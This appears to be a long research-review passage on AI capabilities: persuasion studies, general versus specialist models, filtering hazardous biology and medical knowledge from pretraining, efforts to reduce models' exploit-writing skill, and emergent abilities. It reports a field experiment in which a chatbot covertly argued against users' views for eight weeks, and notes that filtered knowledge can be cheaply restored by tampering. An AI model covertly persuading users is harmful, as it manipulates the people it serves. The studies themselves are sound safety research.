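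All-or-nothing scoring of exploits explains some of the contrast, as it did with biology. Also, a persuasive message can work even if one of its points is weak or false.

Once a model writes fluently, its post-training seems to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. This makes persuasiveness hard to forecast, because a developer could train a model to be a more helpful assistant and accidentally make it more persuasive, as may have happened with GPT-4o. The estimates for scale also concern pretraining, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which has driven much recent progress.

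### Would it work outside an experiment?

A common objection is that the effects don't last. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, when the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. So a single conversation has a small lasting effect, though a campaign could schedule its conversations just before a vote.

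Paid participants might also tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, but that would not easily explain why a shift is still detectable months later, or why people gave up part of their bonus. Participants in the *Levers* experiments also did not have to pay attention for long. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. But they had signed up for a study and were given a political topic to discuss, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

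Chatbots change people's views on candidates in a real election much less than their views on policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about a third of the shift lasted for weeks, and barring the chatbots from using facts cut their effect by more than half.

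*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built a general chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

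Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The model could clearly persuade these people, but in the eight-week group it seldom had much opportunity to. Four in ten people in that group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it.

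Lack of exposure only partly explains the weak effect. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A brief aside about basic income during a conversation about household budgets is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that being seen as biased can itself make a chatbot less persuasive, in a study of 2,144 Americans who discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT.

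The field experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing opinion by secretly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a campaign that argues openly by text message, or a company that trains its model to persuade. Few people have firm views on the topic it tested, so a secret effort on abortion or immigration would probably do even worse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world so far. Successful covert campaigns would be hard to spot, but the field experiment is a reason to think that the lack of evidence partly reflects a real lack of strong persuasion.

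### Training and testing without an answer key

Persuasion is harder to check than hacking, where a program can confirm that an exploit has read a secret file. To find out whether an argument worked, someone has to measure what people believe after hearing it and compare that with the beliefs of similar people who never heard it, so a single conversation isn't enough.

This makes persuasion expensive to train. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments needed tens of thousands of conversations with people. A developer can then use such a model in place of people, but a chatbot trained hard against it may learn to score well without persuading anyone. The ratings that companies already collect from users measure what users like, which can differ from what persuades them. When Velez and colleagues scored replies with a model of user preferences, openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard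 deviations lower than subtle ones. Training a chatbot to please its users may therefore discourage the blunt arguments that work best in experiments, even if it improves other persuasive habits.

Testing is slow for the same reason. Suppose final ratings vary with a standard deviation of σ = 20 points after adjusting for people's earlier views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 1 point between two models, a researcher needs about

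n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 6,300 people per model.

Detecting a jump as large as 4 points takes only about 400 people per model, but the small gains that scaling predicts could easily go unnoticed between one release and the next. Models also change faster than researchers can run experiments on them. Chen, Kalla and Le had to run their second experiment because a new generation of models appeared soon after they launched the first. A company that keeps persuasion on its list of tested risks has to pay for much of this testing again with each new model.

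## Do general-purpose models overtake models built for one field?

A company that wants an expert model can train one for its field or wait for a better general-purpose model. If general training readily produces specialist skill, waiting should often be the better choice. In finance and medicine, general-purpose models overtook specialist ones within months. But most of the winning models also had larger training budgets or newer methods, so these results are weaker evidence for the value of broad training than they seem.

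### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model that the financial data company Bloomberg built to test whether training on financial text makes a model better at financial work. The model had 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. Bloomberg compared it with three general models of the time, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion), on five public financial tasks and twelve of its own.

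BloombergGPT, which was built for finance, usually beat general-purpose models in Bloomberg's own tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists average scores of 64.8 for BloombergGPT, 58.8 for OPT and 45.4 for BLOOM on tasks that involve finding company names in a text and working out which company each refers to. When the task was only to find the names, BLOOM beat BloombergGPT by 64.8 to 62.6. BLOOM is more than three times the size of BloombergGPT, and its size could sometimes make up for less training in finance.

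OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its results for BloombergGPT. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared the two models on public tasks. On chains of numerical questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding names, scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57.

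*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still credits BloombergGPT with having "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks". That was a reasonable conclusion from the comparison with OPT and BLOOM, but by May 2023 GPT-4 had outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the public tasks.

### Medicine

Google made its Med-PaLM models by adapting general models to medicine. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored above 90% with no medical fine-tuning, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 also beat the specialist models on the other eight medical datasets in the study.

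GPT-4 needed an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt to do this. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method's three parts. Software first finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt. Each comes with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer.

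Medprompt works for any subject and needs no advice from doctors, but the solved questions it gave GPT-4 were medical, so the model did get some specialist help. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 96% on MedQA without Medprompt.

Doctors have to find the relevant facts that exam questions supply. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests that skill with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A second language model has the case file and reveals only what the first model asks for. A third grades the diagnosis, and the software adds up the cost of the tests.

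The Microsoft team also built MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

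Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026, alongside its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist.

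MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, which Microsoft did not retrain. These models account for most of its performance. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short, plain prompt, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the study. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost of tests by roughly $3,000 a case. It helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases that model scored about 85% with or without it.

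Memorisation probably doesn't explain these scores. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the other cases.

So a general model can outperform general doctors at difficult diagnosis. The study included no medical model, so it doesn't show whether one would do better still. Microsoft apparently thinks one might, as it is working with the Mayo Clinic to train a healthcare model for release in 2027.

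### Robots

Even the specialist models in robotics grew out of general ones, although general models seem likely to do badly in a field where little of the skill is written down. The usual specialist is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that Google made an influential early one, RT-2, by training a general language model that could process images to output robot actions.

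In 2026 language models began to control robots well without that step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. OpenAI may not have trained Astra to control robots, but 3D modelling is a closely related skill, and a company with robotics staff could also have trained for robot control directly.

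Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

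The results varied widely by task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test covers only language models, so it can't show whether a purpose-built controller would have managed the laundry.

Two other comparisons do include purpose-built systems, and their results differ. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index, on which language models held the top two places in November. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, covers a simulated contest among four language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The language models beat purpose-built controllers at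 following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to one such controller, Paimon, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement, and Playground also ranked newer language models. An example from the contest suggests what the language models lacked. One of them recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. Once prompted to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

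Results also depend on how the model is connected to the robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. It succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test when it could only choose from ready-made movements.

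### Software

The clearest comparison in programming is still between OpenAI's Codex, which had extra training on Python, and a GPT model of the same size without that training. The GPT model solved none of the HumanEval problems.

Comparisons between unrelated models are much harder to interpret. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) reports that CodeLlama-34B, a code model from Meta, beat smaller general models on general tests, including by 11.67 points over Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That lead is hard to believe, because Llama-3-8B scores about 66% on MMLU. CodeLlama-34B would need about 78%, far above the roughly 69% scored by the general version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The paper's results column lists absolute differences, without plus or minus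 signs, and the most likely explanation is that the general models were ahead.

Even with the sign corrected, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of specialisation, because the models differ in size, age and training data. The two kinds of model performed almost equally well at explaining short pieces of code, a task where a code model should have an advantage.

Companies still make coding models, often to save money or time. Microsoft AI offers MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a lightweight model built into its programming tools. The company also advertises the software-engineering scores of MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose model for complex problems.

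### Where purpose-built systems keep an advantage

Purpose-built systems compete best with general-purpose models where the data isn't text. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere at more than a million points around the globe to predict the state six hours later, then repeats the step to produce a ten-day forecast. It has about 37 million parameters, while GPT-3 has almost 5,000 times as many. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Materials scientists use similarly specialised models to predict whether a crystal will be stable.

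A chatbot that has learned a lot of meteorology has no practical way to do GraphCast's calculation in words, but it can run GraphCast and explain the forecast. In these fields, general models are more likely to use the specialist systems than to replace them.

Small specialist models can also do better on narrow text tasks. In the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, one task was to sort news headlines about gold. GPT-4 scored about 86 and BloombergGPT 82, but a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 with at most 340 million parameters, scored about 95. For a bank that only needs to sort millions of headlines, the small model would be cheaper and more accurate.

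Cost also matters in robotics. Toropov estimates that running GPT-6 Astra costs about $5 per episode, which is a lot for moving one object. Playground found that the most capable systems cost the most to run and that robots are still slow.

### Larger, newer or broader?

A general model may outperform a specialized one because it is larger, because its developer used newer methods, or because training on many subjects improves performance on each. Only the last explanation would show that breadth itself is valuable, and few of these comparisons can separate the three.

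| Contest | Winner | Similar size? | Similar date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT and OPT | Specialist | Yes | Within a year |
| Codex and GPT | Specialist | Yes | Yes |
| BloombergGPT and GPT-4 | General, on most tasks | GPT-4's size is secret | Yes |
| Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | General | Both sizes are secret | Yes |
| Language models and robot controllers | Mixed | Probably not | Often not |

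The specialist model outperformed the general one in both comparisons where the two were known to be similar in size. We would expect this if training in a field helps and a large enough general model can make up for the lack of it.

Parameter counts are only part of what "larger" means. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so GPT-NeoX had

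(20 × 472) / (50.6 × 569) ≈ 0.33

of BloombergGPT's. Beating GPT-NeoX was therefore weak evidence for financial training. OPT is the better comparison, although it also had fewer training tokens.

"Newer" is also an imprecise term. GPT-4 and BloombergGPT came out in the same month, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and Bloomberg had not trained its model to do so. That difference alone could add many points to GPT-4's score on a question-answering task. A later release date also doesn't guarantee a better score, since GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on Microsoft's difficult cases when both had only the plain prompt.

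The best evidence that breadth itself helps comes from small models that Aryabumi and colleagues built, all the same size and trained on the same amount of data. Adding code to that data improved the models' reasoning by only a few percent and somewhat reduced their factual knowledge. An improvement that small can't explain a gap like 76% to 43%.

Breadth probably matters more for commercial reasons. A model that serves programmers, doctors and bankers can earn back a training budget that no single field would justify. A specialist model built on last year's general model then has to compete with a successor that cost much more to train. Prompting methods such as Medprompt and MAI-DxO avoid this problem because their makers can move them to the next model without retraining anything.

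A company could get the benefits of both kinds of model by giving the newest general model extra training in one field. To find out what that training adds, it would have to test the model before and after, with equally careful prompting each time. Microsoft could publish such a comparison for the model it is developing with the Mayo Clinic.

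## Can one field be removed while general skill is kept?

Researchers can filter a field's text out of a model's training data and then test what the model can still do in that field. If the skill disappears, it depended on that text. If it remains, it probably came from general ability, though the filter may have missed some of the text.

Most of these experiments are meant to improve safety by producing models that are useful in general but ignorant of, for example, dangerous virology. The experiments are also the closest thing to a controlled test of where a specialist skill comes from.

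### Biology without the hazardous documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored about half of them.

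The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team discarded questions that other models could guess without reading them. The team also ran a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not measurably drop.

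The removal was also fairly durable, withstanding more than ten times as much deliberate tampering as the best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 new questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. This time the filtered models did well. They had lost the facts but could still read a biology abstract and find the answer. But the team had designed the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the result doesn't show that the models could solve a hard problem if given the facts. Even the unfiltered model only reached about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and we can't learn much from models this weak about skills that require long reasoning.

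### Medicine, a few words at a time

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because if an article about a water-saving greenhouse mentions salmonella in one sentence, the filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford instead hid only the medical tokens and trained on the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

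They expressed the damage as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens. These numbers sound more dramatic than the difference in skill, because prediction improves slowly as computing grows. By the rule of thumb behind Arora and Goyal's theory, avoidable error halves when a model and its data both grow tenfold, which takes about 100 times the computing. A slowdown of 7,000 would then correspond to

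2^(log 7,000 / log 100) ≈ 3.8

times as much avoidable error on medical text, and a slowdown of 30 to about 1.7 times as much. The rule comes from general text, so this is only a rough conversion.

The models still answered ordinary health questions badly. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Scores on biology questions fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects stayed about the same.

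As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. This is encouraging for filtering much larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The difference may be small for medical facts but is probably much larger for exploit writing, because a model can learn how software behaves from ordinary programs that never mention security.

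### Keeping the field in a removable part of the model

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) criticises the filter from *Deep Ignorance* for this. The filter catches 98% of the documents it should, but its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. It removed 8.4% of the collection, so if that precision held throughout, 4.7% of all documents were removed needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their models' general scores didn't visibly suffer. The same choice might do more damage if a company filtered out a field closer to its customers' work.

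Shilov and colleagues propose knowledge localisation, which steers a field's knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can later delete. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for one field, such as biology. When the model trains on a passage labelled as biology, only the reserved part changes. For some of the passages labelled as other subjects, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining passages can change the whole network. After training, they delete the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

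One test of localisation used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, since the model could still learn chemistry from an article that contained some biology. However, it slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as wasting 5% or 6% of the training budget would. The removal was about as durable as with the stricter filter.

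The method works well even when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. They then deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish. The remaining model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part had begun to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

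These models are tiny, and the team measured only how well they predicted text. No one has tested whether localisation would remove a specialist skill from a model that has one.

### How much carries over from neighbouring data?

Protein models show transfer more clearly because they learn from protein sequences and can't learn about a field from passing mentions in text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all known types of protein and others with viral proteins left out. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. Each model's score is the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

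| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | All proteins | No viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models improved just as much on other proteins but got only 36% of the gain on viral ones, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. So perhaps a third of the larger models' extra skill with viruses came from learning about proteins in general, and the rest required viral data. That third may be a slight overestimate, because this filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

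There was also little transfer within the field. When the team removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models mostly got worse only at those families. Most of the drop in performance from removing all viruses came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best and so had the most skill to lose.

This filtering was a weak safeguard. Someone with a modest budget and suitable data could restore nearly all of the lost performance, though the cost rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the removal in *Deep Ignorance* would also be cheap to reverse for someone with the right data and expertise. The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other safeguards, most of which fail much sooner, and concede that the absolute amount of tampering in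 their tests was small.

### Anthropic's attempt to reduce hacking skill

In April 2026, Anthropic tried something similar on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Bathgate reports in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities* that the company tried to make the model worse at cybersecurity while improving it at other work. According to The Decoder, it did this during training. The filters that block dangerous requests once a model is in use are a separate measure, and they were off for the scores below. The figures for the three newer models come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, and the 15.2% comes from *Firefox 147*, an online summary of an earlier card.

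| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 67%, later 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 15.2% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: full exploit | under 1% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Anthropic called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's general tests, and Mythos Preview was stronger overall than both.

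Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 but very slightly worse at reproducing software flaws, if we use the later CyberGym score for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with Opus 4.7. We would expect this pattern if an attempt to reduce the model's hacking skill had partly succeeded. But the share of Firefox attempts that gained at least partial control more than doubled, which is hard to explain if the model had lost much of that skill.

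We can't tell how much Anthropic's effort to reduce this skill in Opus 4.7 achieved, because there is no public version of the model trained without it. The effort might have prevented a much larger rise, or it might have done almost nothing. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the models before and after it doesn't solve this, since their other training also differs. If Anthropic dropped the effort for Opus 4.8, that could explain the later rise, but so could better programming skill. The test setup can also matter more than the small difference between two models, as the change in Opus 4.6's score from 67% to 73.8% suggests.

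Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. The model still wrote full exploits in 131 of 250 Firefox attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, it achieved full code execution 99 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.8. Leaving out deliberate training on security tasks was not enough to prevent the model from learning to write exploits.

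There are reasons for caution. The word "deliberately" does not rule out training on related tasks, and the training data included text that other models had written. Opus 5's knowledge also extends to May 2026, when the Firefox flaws were already public, so its training data may have included discussion of them. But familiarity with those flaws can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 also did well in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, taking over The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts.

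Anthropic rates Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as similar at AI research, and they were almost equally good at finding flaws, each making progress on about 80% of the targets in Anthropic's open-source test. But Mythos 5 wrote full Firefox exploits in 88% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52%. General ability therefore seems to account for much of a model's skill at writing exploits, but not all of it. Security tasks in Mythos 5's training could explain the gap, as could a larger pretrained model.

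### Which skills can a developer remove?

These results suggest that a developer can remove a skill that depends on uncommon facts, such as which mutations researchers saw in a particular experiment, but will struggle to remove one that depends on general reasoning or code. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, and tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to produce toxic text, and in earlier work by other researchers, removing such text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour.

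Skills can be removed too, so the division into facts and reasoning isn't quite right. Spanish is a skill, with grammar as well as vocabulary, and Shilov and colleagues removed it almost completely. Programming involves a lot of reasoning, yet the models that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931 could hardly program. Removal worked in both cases because almost everything that teaches the skill was missing.

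Whether a developer can remove one field and keep general skill seems to depend on whether it can separate the text that teaches that field from the text it wants to keep. Hazardous virology is fairly easy to separate from other web text. Exploit writing is harder because a model can learn much of what it needs from bug reports, patches and ordinary programs, and removing all of those would also ruin its ability to program. Persuasion would be harder still, since people argue in nearly every kind of text and models seem to become persuasive largely by writing coherently.

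None of these experiments removed security writing while keeping all the code, which would be the fairest test for exploits. Such a test would need much stronger models than the filtering studies used, since models that can't exploit anything would score the same whether or not they had trained on that writing.

Many specialist skills will fall in between. Working out why a virology experiment failed takes facts about the virus and the equipment, and the ability to rule out explanations one by one. Filtering would probably remove many of the facts but leave most of the troubleshooting ability. The filtered model might fail the Virology Capabilities Test and still be useful to someone who can supply the missing facts.

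## Do new skills appear suddenly?

If an untargeted skill improved a little with each larger model, developers would be able to anticipate it. Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether skills improve this way, and later experiments have settled part of the dispute. The models they argued about are now obsolete, but the same question arises with any test that gives credit only for complete success.

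### The original dispute

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and the largest models did much better. Many came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion scored well above it. Because the small models' scores were flat, extrapolating from them would not have predicted the improvement.

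Researchers could also misjudge why a large model failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM, which was three times as large, later succeeded without the design changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. As with the all-or-nothing virology questions, if errors are independent and a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while whole-answer accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

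"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can come from how models are scored. It tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and found that performance improved smoothly with size when it counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. A larger set of problems also showed that even the small models sometimes got a whole answer right, which earlier tests had too few problems to detect. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper also created an apparent jump in a steadily improving image classifier by giving credit only when it classified every image in a set correctly.

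GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If an answer has three digits and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of getting each digit right also rose a lot, but much more steadily, from under 22% in the versions below 6 billion parameters to 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion.

Stanford HAI reported at the time that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable jumps. The paper was more careful and said it was not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that the probability that small models gave to correct answers was already rising while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that the lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred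 on classification tasks, which don't need a long answer.

### Ten steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any task that fails if any step fails. A task of ten steps, each done correctly with probability p, succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The last column below gives H, the number of steps a model can complete half the time, which is the solution to pᴴ = 0.5.

| Chance of getting each step right | Ten steps | Fifty steps | Steps completed half the time |
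|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 69 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it takes success on a fifty-step task from rare to fairly routine. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, in general, once models get more than about 80% of single steps right, small further gains let them complete much longer tasks.

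A complete exploit works only if every step in a series succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 produced Firefox exploits in about 1% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 72%. If an exploit took fifty equally hard steps, this rise would require reliability per step to increase only from 91% to 99%. With ten steps, it would require a much larger increase, from 63% to 97%. The real steps are not equally hard and there is no agreed way to count them, so this calculation shows only that steady improvement could produce the jump.

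Even if the improvement was steady, the result can be just as dangerous. An attacker gains nothing from nine correct steps out of ten, so the all-or-nothing score measures the harm. Attackers can also try again. With about an 11% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 68% chance of at least one success.

Forecasting is also difficult, partly because small errors compound. Someone who expects 98% reliability on each step of a fifty-step task will predict a success rate of 36%. If the reliability is actually 99%, the success rate will be 61%. Early signs are easy to miss. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test with 250 attempts will probably record no successes.

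Real errors aren't independent either. *h1* (2025) describes a model that solved 82.8% of single school mathematics problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Training on chains of up to three problems then raised its score on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Carrying results from one step to the next seems to be a separate skill that tests of single steps don't measure. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, which raises their success on long tasks. Forecasters therefore have to test some long tasks directly, ideally with credit for partial progress.

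### Multiple-choice questions

Long answers can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that predicting scores on these tests requires predicting how much probability the model will give each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each of the other three options 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.5.

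Researchers measured how closely performance on individual questions tracked the amount of computing used in training, across five families of models. When they scored performance by the raw log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they compared that probability with the probabilities of the wrong options, only about 40% did. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

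The 2023 paper recommended the Brier score as a smoother alternative. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true answer, so it gives credit for being nearly right. But it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, and in the 2024 study it did not restore the lost predictability.

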